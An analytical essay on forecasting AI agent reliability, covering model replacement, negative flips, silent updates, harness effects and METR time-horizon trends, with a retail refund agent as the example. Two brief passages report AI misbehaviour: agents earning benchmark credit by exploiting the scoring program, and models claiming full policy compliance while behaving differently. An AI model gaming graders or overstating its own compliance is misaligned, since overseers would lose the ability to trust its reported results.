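Even if the agent never changes, its owner can learn which requests to give it. In the earlier example, split refunds made up a tenth of requests but caused most of the failures. If the owner sends split refunds to staff, the agent's failure rate falls from 1.25% to 0.5%. On a chart of failures per run, the agent appears to have improved. The owner can make this gain only once for each type of request the agent handles badly, and the rate cannot fall below 0.5% unless the owner finds that the agent fails more often on some kinds of simple returns than on others.

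*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how quickly people can learn where an AI system makes mistakes. It treats possible tasks as points on a line. The system has correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Users encounter wide gaps more often than the average gap width suggests. If half the gaps are 2 units wide and half are 8, the average width is 5. But a user whose tasks fall evenly along the line will be in an 8-unit gap 80% of the time, and the gaps they land in will average 6.8 units.

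Users can't see the gaps, so they have to learn a map of the system's reliability by checking its work. They assume that similar tasks have similar reliability, which allows each check to provide some information about nearby tasks. Gans derives this bound:

m_t ≤ 4σ²γ_t / (t − t₀)

Here m_t is the user's uncertainty about the least familiar kind of task after t checks, and σ² is the noise in each check. The term γ_t is the most information that t checks could give about the whole map, and t₀ is the number of checks needed to reduce the uncertainty to the level of the noise.

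The number of ways in which tasks can differ strongly affects γ_t. For one moderately rough kind of map, and ignoring slowly changing factors, a tenfold cut in the bound takes about 22 times as many checks if tasks differ in only one respect, such as the size of the order, and about 22,000 times as many if they differ in ten. This is why Gans expects users to learn quickly where a system works in a narrow, standardised job, such as processing refunds on a fixed form, and slowly in open-ended work, such as assisting an owner with whatever they ask.

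The result guarantees that uncertainty falls at least this fast for a user who always tests the tasks they know least about, so it is a minimum speed, although Gans calls it a speed limit. Few businesses would test this way with real payments. His paper is theoretical and has no data on how fast actual users learn.

Cautious users who give an AI system only the tasks they believe are safe learn nothing about how it performs on the rest. Suppose the retailer has sent all split refunds to staff for a year, and a new model could now handle them perfectly. The owner will not find out, because the agent never receives one. Gans calls this an abstention trap, and shows that improvements in areas users avoid do not benefit them until someone tries the system there again. The retailer could avoid this by giving the agent a few split refunds after each upgrade and having staff check the results before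 any money leaves the account.

An upgrade may make an AI system worse at some tasks, as the three OpenAI models did progressively worse on Li and colleagues' business tasks. Gans assumes this never happens, so users can safely keep delegating the tasks they already trust the system with. If it can happen, the retailer would have to recheck the simple returns as well after an upgrade.

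## How replacing the model breaks the curve

When a supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, the retailer gets a different system under the same name. The new model may read an ambiguous message differently, or follow a different part of the refund policy when two parts conflict. It has its own failure rate, which falls at its own pace if engineers repair its faults. The old version's log shows how often that version failed, but it contains no information about whether the failure rate will rise or fall at the next replacement, or by how much.

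The best available model changes often. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and 17 models took first place on it between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days before them. Some of the 17 led by less than the index's margin of error, so a count that excluded them would give longer leads.

A model can stay in use after another overtakes it, so the retailer could keep one model for a year if its supplier still offered it. If the retailer switched to every new leader, a typical version would handle about 24,500 refunds. That is plenty to measure the overall failure rate, but only about 245 of them would be split refunds with a foreign card, too few to show 99% reliability on that type.

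### Three versions that do not learn

Suppose the retailer uses three versions for 1,000 requests each. None of them learns, so each fails at a constant rate.

| Version | Runs | Failures | Total failures so far | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Second | 1,001–2,000 | 40 | 140 | 4% |
| Third | 2,001–3,000 | 50 | 190 | 5% |

An analyst who ignores the versions might fit a power law through the totals at runs 1,000 and 3,000:

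- β = ln(190/100) / ln(3,000/1,000) = 0.58
- u(3,000) = 0.58 × 190/3,000 = 3.7%
- u(6,000) = 3.7% × 2^(−0.42) = 2.8%

At run 6,000, the third version will still fail 5% of the time. Between runs 3,000 and 6,000, the curve predicts 95 failures, but the agent will have about 150. The curve also predicts a 1% failure rate at about run 70,000, four and a half months away, but the third version will never reach that rate.

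Fitting the curve to every failure instead of two totals helps only a little. If the failures are spread evenly within each version, the maximum-likelihood formula gives a β of 0.77, a current rate of 4.9% and a forecast of 4.1% at run 6,000. The current rate is now nearly right, but the curve still predicts a decline. The failure rate fell because the retailer replaced the first version, and further runs will not cause another replacement. The 95% interval for β, 0.66 to 0.88, could therefore be mistaken for strong evidence that the agent improves with use.

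The power law through the two totals misstates when failures occurred within the first version. That version had 50 failures in its first 500 runs and 50 in its next 500, but the power law puts 67 of those 100 failures in the first 500 runs.

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes a model that fits this record better. It assumes that reliability changes only when developers install an upgrade, and that an upgrade can raise or lower it:

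P_u = P₀ + ΔP₁ + ΔP₂ + … + ΔP_u

Here P₀ is the original reliability and each ΔP is the change from one upgrade. For the refund agent, this gives 90% + 6% − 1% = 95%. The formula describes past changes exactly, but forecasting with it requires an estimate of the next ΔP. A fuller form of the model estimates the effect of an upgrade from the amount of code that developers modified. That might work for small patches, but it is little help with a new language model, which replaces all the weights whether it is better or worse.

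### Version terms and change points

The simplest remedy is to give each version its own terms in the growth model:

ln u = a_v + b_v s

Here s is the number of runs since version v went into use, a_v sets its starting failure rate, and b_v sets how quickly that rate changes. In the example, every b_v is zero, so each version has a constant failure rate. The model then has three parameters, one more than the power law, but its AIC score is still about 14 points lower (better). The model forecasts a 5% failure rate for as long as the third version stays in use, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

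Pan and colleagues recommend recording the model version, tools, memory rules and document collection with each failure, so that analysts can include a term for each. They know of no public record of agents at work that combines this information with exposure, so nobody has tested models with these terms on agents in the field.

The drawback is that each version needs its own data. The third version had 50 failures and the second had 40. If the two were equally reliable, a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 5% one, the retailer would need about 6,700 runs, or nearly two weeks of business, per version.

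If the log does not show when the version changed, an analyst can search for the change point. For each possible date, the analyst compares the likelihood of the record under one constant rate with its likelihood under separate rates before and after that date. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of these likelihoods. If the date is known beforehand, a value above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. After a search of most of the record, the threshold for the highest value rises to about 9, because testing many dates makes a high value more likely to occur by chance.

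The statistic is about 30 for the switch from the first version to the second, so the search would find it easily, but only 1.1 for the switch from the second to the third. An analyst would therefore conclude that the agent had improved once and then stayed the same. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) cites papers on growth models with change points that go back to at least 2005. These models can detect a step only after it has happened.

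### Repairs that arrive together

Engineers can predict a step if they know what is in it, as in the earlier forecast from a list of repaired faults. The US military's handbook on reliability growth, MIL-HDBK-189, includes a model by Crow for delayed fixes, which engineers collect during a test and install together at the end. It adds a term for repairable faults that have not yet appeared. In a simple form, the predicted failure rate after the repairs is:

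u_new = u_A + (1 − d)u_B + dh

Here u_A is the failure rate from faults the engineers won't repair, and u_B is the rate from faults they will repair once they see them. A typical repair removes a share d of failures, and new kinds of repairable fault are still appearing at rate h when the test ends.

Suppose that 10 of the third version's 50 failures came from faults the engineers will not fix, so u_A is 1% and u_B is 4%. If repairs remove 80% of the failures they address and a new kind of fault still appears about once every 100 runs, the predicted rate is 1% + 0.8% + 0.8%, or 2.6%. Without the last term, it would be 1.8%.

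This works for a release that contains a known list of repairs and changes nothing else. A new AI model does not come with such a list. It may remove faults that nobody reported and add others that nobody has seen, so the retailer has no basis for estimating d.

### How much an old record is worth

The retailer could keep using the old evidence but give it less weight. Suppose a fourth version fails 12 times in its first 200 runs, a failure rate of 6%. Adding the third version's 50 failures in 1,000 runs at full weight lowers the estimate to 5.2%. The right weight depends on how much one version usually differs from the next.

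Let τ be the typical size of a step, measured as the change in the logarithm of the failure rate. If the old version failed r times, the logarithm of its failure rate has a variance of about 1/r. The step to the new version adds τ² to that variance. The old record is therefore worth about this many failures of the new version:

1 / (1/r + τ²)

The failure rate fell 60% at the first model change and rose 25% at the second, which gives a τ of about 0.67. The third version's 50 failures therefore count as about two failures of the fourth, and its 1,000 runs as only about 43. Adding them to the fourth version's own results at that weight gives an estimated failure rate of 5.8%. A longer record of the third version would hardly help, since even 500 failures in 10,000 runs would still count as only about two.

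Before the fourth version has handled any requests, the same calculation gives it a failure rate between about 1% and 19%. This range is rough because two steps are far too few to estimate τ well. Old evidence is much more useful when changes are small. For a series of minor repairs with a τ of 0.1, the 50 failures would count as about 33.

In Zhao and colleagues' calculation for self-driving cars, the old version's miles counted for more when the assessor was more confident that the new version was no worse.

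### Answers that an update breaks

A new version can have a better average and still fail on requests that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such a case a negative flip, and a case that goes from wrong to right a positive flip. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test requests right. The new one gets 30 of the old failures right but fails on 15 requests that used to work, so it gets 965 right. The negative flip rate is 1.5% of all requests. Some researchers divide instead by the 950 requests that the old version got right, which gives 1.6%.

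Negative flips matter more as an agent becomes more reliable, because an update has fewer old failures to fix. If the old version gets 990 of 1,000 requests right, an update that breaks 1.5% of those makes the agent worse overall even if it fixes all ten old failures.

Negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, have been common for years. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them throughout tests of text classifiers, even after very slight changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flip rates above 60% in some language model updates, and more flips where the overall gain was small. It also found many in a summarisation task, where any decline in a continuous score counted as a flip.

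Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed. Each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. Some of the new errors were on easy questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

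Sheng and Lu ran each model once per question at temperature zero, with reasoning switched off. The same comparison would be misleading for an agent whose results vary from run to run. If both versions have an independent 95% chance of success on every request, single runs will show negative flips on 4.75% of requests, even though the success rate hasn't changed. The retailer would need to run each request several times to tell whether the new model had become less reliable on it or had failed by chance.

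Predicting which requests an update will break is also hard. Sheng and Lu tested whether the new model's confidence could identify them. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, a random negative flip looked riskier than a random unbroken answer 82% to 85% of the time. When the test did not use knowledge of which old answers were correct, which businesses usually lack, this fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Comparing the two models' outputs worked better on some programming and mathematics tasks, but no single signal was best on every task.

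The retailer might still keep the old version and send it the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions in each test, which caught 40% of the negative flips in one mathematics test. But the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right, and only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

Instructions that work with one model may not work as well with its replacement. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona, memory and rules, and tested them 5,760 times on following policy in 12 regulated fields. Some, but not all, replacements significantly changed the agent's behaviour. The shared rules and memory greatly improved compliance in one model but barely affected it in the other two. Every model claimed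 to comply fully, so asking a new model whether it will follow a refund policy is no substitute for testing it.

### Updates that nobody announced

A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, warns that providers periodically adjust the models they host and do not always publish a list of changes. Such a change often makes answers slightly worse across many conversations without causing any error messages.

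A silent model update is hard to confirm. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated AI agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, all eight runs showed the effect the researchers were measuring, with an average strength of 1.18. In June, they repeated the experiment with the same dated model name and procedure, and the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. Chance cannot plausibly explain this change, and the researchers consider a silent update the only plausible cause. However, a fault in the measuring software could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

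*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a smaller example from tests of several Claude models. A database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. The researchers suspected a change in the supplier's infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could produce the same result. The paper's comparison of named versions is more useful. Some newer models failed tasks requiring structured output, and one wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. A change like that could stop the retailer's harness from reading a correct refund decision.

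A daily alarm can catch a large silent change. With a 2% failure rate and 500 requests a day, the retailer expects ten failures a day. If the alarm goes off at 20 or more failures, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, there will be a false alarm about once every 290 days. If an update doubles the failure rate, the alarm will go off after about two days on average. If the rate rises only to 2.5%, the alarm will take about a month, by which time the agent will have made around 80 extra mistakes. A lower threshold would catch the smaller rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

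### Jumps that the metric creates

Some sudden jumps come from how people measure success. Suppose an agent's errors at each step of a task are independent, and one error spoils the result. Each new version in this table makes a fifth as many errors per step as the one before.

| Errors per step | Success on a 5-step refund | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% |
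| 0.2% | 99% | 82% |
| 0.04% | 99.8% | 96% |

Each new version cuts the error rate per step by the same proportion. On the 100-step task, however, the first version almost never succeeds and the third usually does. An analyst who looked only at whether tasks were completed might conclude that the agent had suddenly gained a new ability, and that progress slowed sharply with the fourth version.

The analyst could have predicted the jump from 0.6% to 37% by counting errors per step, provided the next version continued the pattern. Partial results can help for the same reason, as the average number of completed steps did on AISI's simulated corporate network.

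A jump of this kind still matters to an owner who needs all 100 steps done. The metric affects the shape of the curve and how easy it is to extrapolate, but it doesn't make the completed tasks any less useful.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such jumps in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It concluded that researchers could not predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

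Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. They plotted the results again with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth improvement, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail metric should still count as emergent if it grows smoothly when partial answers earn credit.

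Later work suggests that the choice of metric does not fully explain sudden improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and compared their exam results with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy and two continuous metrics, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, though only in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

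The dispute is about models that grow or train for longer, but running a refund agent repeatedly doesn't enlarge its model or train it further. The lesson for forecasting is that a smooth metric can make some jumps predictable but may not reveal an approaching threshold. If none of the models in a record has crossed the threshold, even a continuous score may show almost no change until a later model does.

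### Steps that come from the harness

A change in the harness can matter as much as a change of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules. Its score depends on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people, so it is not a success rate. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day.

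| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

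OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why this could happen. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of Astra.

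Mixing results from the two harnesses exaggerates the improvement between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which was widely repeated, including in The Next Web's own earlier coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an improvement of about 55 percentage points, and ARC Prize describes it as a "step-function change". The other 37 points in the comparison came from using a different harness.

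The retailer could make the same mistake if it rewrote its harness the same week a new model arrived. *AI Assurance* describes changing the model and the instructions together as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. Suppose the old model fails on 5% of requests with the old harness and 4% with the new one, while the new model fails on 7% with the old harness and 2% with the new one. If the retailer tested the new model only with the old harness, it would reject the model that works best with the new harness. Testing all four combinations on the same requests would avoid this.

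### Retesting after each change

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set from changed conditions. The fixed set shows whether requests that used to work still do. The fresh set matters because engineers may gradually tune the agent to the fixed one, and because the retailer's requests change.

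*RADE* also proposes a measure of drift, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome. For refunds, the types might be paying, refusing, asking a question and passing the case to staff. If the type changes for 30 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 3%, and staff can inspect those 30. Some changes may be improvements. The measure misses cases in which both versions pay but the new one pays the wrong amount, so the retailer also has to check whether the results are correct.

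Before a new model issues any refunds, the retailer can test it on copies of live requests and compare its proposed refunds with the correct ones. Showing 99.9% reliability this way would take six days without a failure. Customers in the copied conversations were replying to the old model, and their replies may not answer the new model's questions, so the retailer should also have staff check the new model's first real conversations. It should keep the old model available until those checks are done, if the supplier has not already withdrawn it.

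## Trends fitted across successive models

The main reply to the problem of step changes is that forecasters don't need to predict each one. The leading models change every couple of months and usually improve, so good and bad steps may partly cancel out and leave a steady trend. An insurer can forecast a year's fire claims in the same way, without knowing which houses will burn.

Suppose each new model adds half a doubling to some measure of ability on average, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. One new model will typically bring anything from no improvement to a full doubling. Sixteen new models, if their gains are independent, will bring eight doublings on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √16, or two doublings. The standard deviation is four times as large as for one model, but the expected improvement is 16 times as large. This calculation assumes that the average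 gain stays the same. If developers start to improve their models faster or slower, every later gain shifts in the same direction, so the resulting errors add up instead of cancelling out.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind uses time horizons, the task lengths at which models reach a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are measured. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is one a new hire could finish in two hours, though someone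 who knew the project might need much less.

METR then connects the model to a harness, uses a few practice tasks to adjust the set-up, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task. Programs score the runs, and reviewers correct the scores of any that earned credit by exploiting the scoring program.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This gives the chance of success P on a task that takes people time t:

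P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will build software instead of buying it, gives the highest measured horizons as 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. Both are for Claude Mythos Preview and imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve would give the model a 34% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

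The curve describes the set of tasks as a whole. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. The table shows some of the 50% horizons used to fit the line.

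| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

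The first five values come from a table METR published in January 2026. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so its current figures differ somewhat. The 80% horizons are several times shorter, but METR describes the two trends as very similar.

### How the start date changes the forecast

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and published doubling times for three periods. The last two columns of this table extend each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

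| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the fastest trend predicts a task length more than 20 times that of the slowest. The slowest implies that agents will complete about half of two-week tasks by late 2027, and the fastest implies the same for tasks that take most of a working year.

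Malo and colleagues later obtained a doubling time of 129 days for models released since 2023. On that trend, the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Their fit to models released since 2019 puts the same threshold in November 2028. That date falls outside the interval because the interval allows for variation among the chosen models but not for the choice of start date.

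An early start date includes more models in the fit, which makes the trend line less sensitive to any one of them. A late start date is better if the pace has changed, but it leaves few points, and METR gave no confidence interval for its 89-day figure. The forecaster also picks the start date after seeing the plot. Starting the line just before three impressive releases will show rapid growth even if those models scored well by luck.

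The fitted trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, although none of the models had changed. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this range, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from crossing it. But that can't explain the later growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, when the horizon rose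 from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

Errors in the human times affect the slope less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler varied how those times entered the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A consistent error could still make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. That would not change the slope, but at a 129-day doubling time it would shift a forecast date by about five months. The slope could be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

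### Why the longest horizons were unreliable

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. If the model completes nearly everything, many curves fit the results about equally well, with some crossing 50% just beyond the longest tasks and others much further out. The newsletter Understanding AI uses this to explain the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval's upper end is more than 12 times its lower end, a difference of about 15 months of progress if the length doubles every 129 days.

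The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR's new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, one wrong estimate can considerably change a strong model's horizon.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Malo and colleagues followed METR's rule of leaving such measurements out of the trend. This prevents them from distorting the fit, but it excludes models because they scored highly, so it can make the recent trend look slower than it is.

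The usual chart therefore could not show whether progress sped up or slowed down in mid-2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

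Adding longer tasks to a test suite lets it measure longer horizons, but it also changes the mix of tasks, as the January revision did. A forecaster who combines horizons from the old and new suites could mistake the change of suite for a change in the pace of progress. Measuring several older models on the new suite would show how much the change affects their horizons.

### How earlier forecasts did

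Malo and colleagues tested the trend by fitting it only to leading models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025. All eight leading models that METR measured afterwards had longer 50% horizons than this trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. If the fitted trend doubled about every seven months, a typical model arrived roughly a year earlier than predicted.

Eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models shared many advances in training. They are better seen as one change of pace that affected all eight. The errors accumulated because the average step had become larger. A forecaster who expected growth to continue was right about the direction but about a year off in predicting when a given model would become available.

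In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had become faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR now put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Even if horizons doubled only every 196 days, the slow trend, they would reach about 38 hours by the end of December. But METR's estimate was too imprecise to show how wrong she had been. If the true horizon was at the lower end of METR's interval, the same trend would reach only about 17 hours, close to her original forecast.

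Other forecasts predict scores on a particular benchmark. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared one-step and two-step methods. A one-step method draws an S-shaped curve directly from a model's release date, or the amount of computation used to train it, to its score. A two-step method first predicts a general measure of ability and then converts it into a score:

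- One step: score = σ(a × date + b)
- Two steps: ability = c × date + d, then score = σ(e × ability + f)

The logistic function σ keeps every score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured ability either by Elo ratings, which come from users voting between pairs of answers, or by PC-1, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks. The line that predicts ability from date uses only the leading models, but the curve that predicts score from ability can also use weaker ones, so it has more data.

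To compare the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They then used each method to predict every group after the first, fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for leading models on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
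| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step helped in both cases when the forecast started from the release date, but forecasting from computation through Elo was the worst method. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for a year ahead.

In early 2025, the researchers used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, they predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best available one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The 54% forecast appears to have been too low, since Devstral-2, which was not the strongest model of its time, averaged 63.5% in runs collected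 by Bjarnason and colleagues, though with a different harness.

The two forecasts differ because they assume different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' simple harness and 62% with the best public one. The researchers expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with good harnesses and in January 2028 with the simple one, so in their forecasts a better harness brings that score forward by nearly two years.

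Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, was much less precise. They expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years reflects the uncertainty honestly, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove.

Forecasts from data of about the same age therefore missed in opposite directions. The horizon trend was too slow for the models that followed, and the forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was slightly too fast. Adjusting both forecasts for the same change in the pace of progress would have improved one and made the other worse.

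### Whether the line will bend

METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit an S-curve to the data, because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but they don't show that there is none.

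Suppose horizons at first double every 129 days but follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 200 hours. By the time the horizon reaches 16 hours, the doubling time has risen only to about 140 days. Malo and colleagues' 95% interval for their own estimate is 102 to 154 days, so a forecaster could not detect the slowdown from the data. Yet an exponential would take about 14 months to go from 16 to 167 hours, while the S-curve would take about 25 months and never reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

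Benchmark scores avoid part of this problem because they have a known maximum of 100%. Nobody knows where time horizons would level off, or what would cause them to.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line is partly a product of the method. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task will tend to continue the line. METR also concentrates on models it expects to advance the frontier, and developers train their models on tasks similar to METR's. These points help to explain why the line keeps rising, but not how fast it rises, which depends on how soon developers release a model that solves the extra tasks. If that took a year instead of a few months, the line would be flatter.

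The trend line could also steepen. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The evidence for a steeper line depends partly on models that customers cannot buy. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, but he considers that explanation untenable once METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. A single jump worth four months of progress would make every later forecast date four months earlier, while a doubled pace would extend the lead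 over the old trend by another month every month. A retailer would benefit only when Anthropic released the models.

### From the best model to one user's task

METR fits its trend line to the best models of their time, but a retailer may use a supplier whose models are not among them. The online commentator tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon at 39 minutes, when o3's was about 90 and Claude Opus 4's about 80. If horizons double every four months, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly five months behind o3. A retailer free to switch suppliers could avoid such a gap, but would have to retest its agent after each switch.

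The trend also comes from tasks unlike most routine work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster cannot apply the horizons measured on software tasks to refunds.

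A batch of 500 refunds also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a manager could divide them among many people. If a person needs five minutes for a refund, the curve for Claude Mythos Preview predicts success about 99% of the time. The best model that Li and colleagues tested on short business requests scored 66.5%. They tested other models on different work, but the gap shows that a trend fitted to software tasks can be far from the results a retailer gets.

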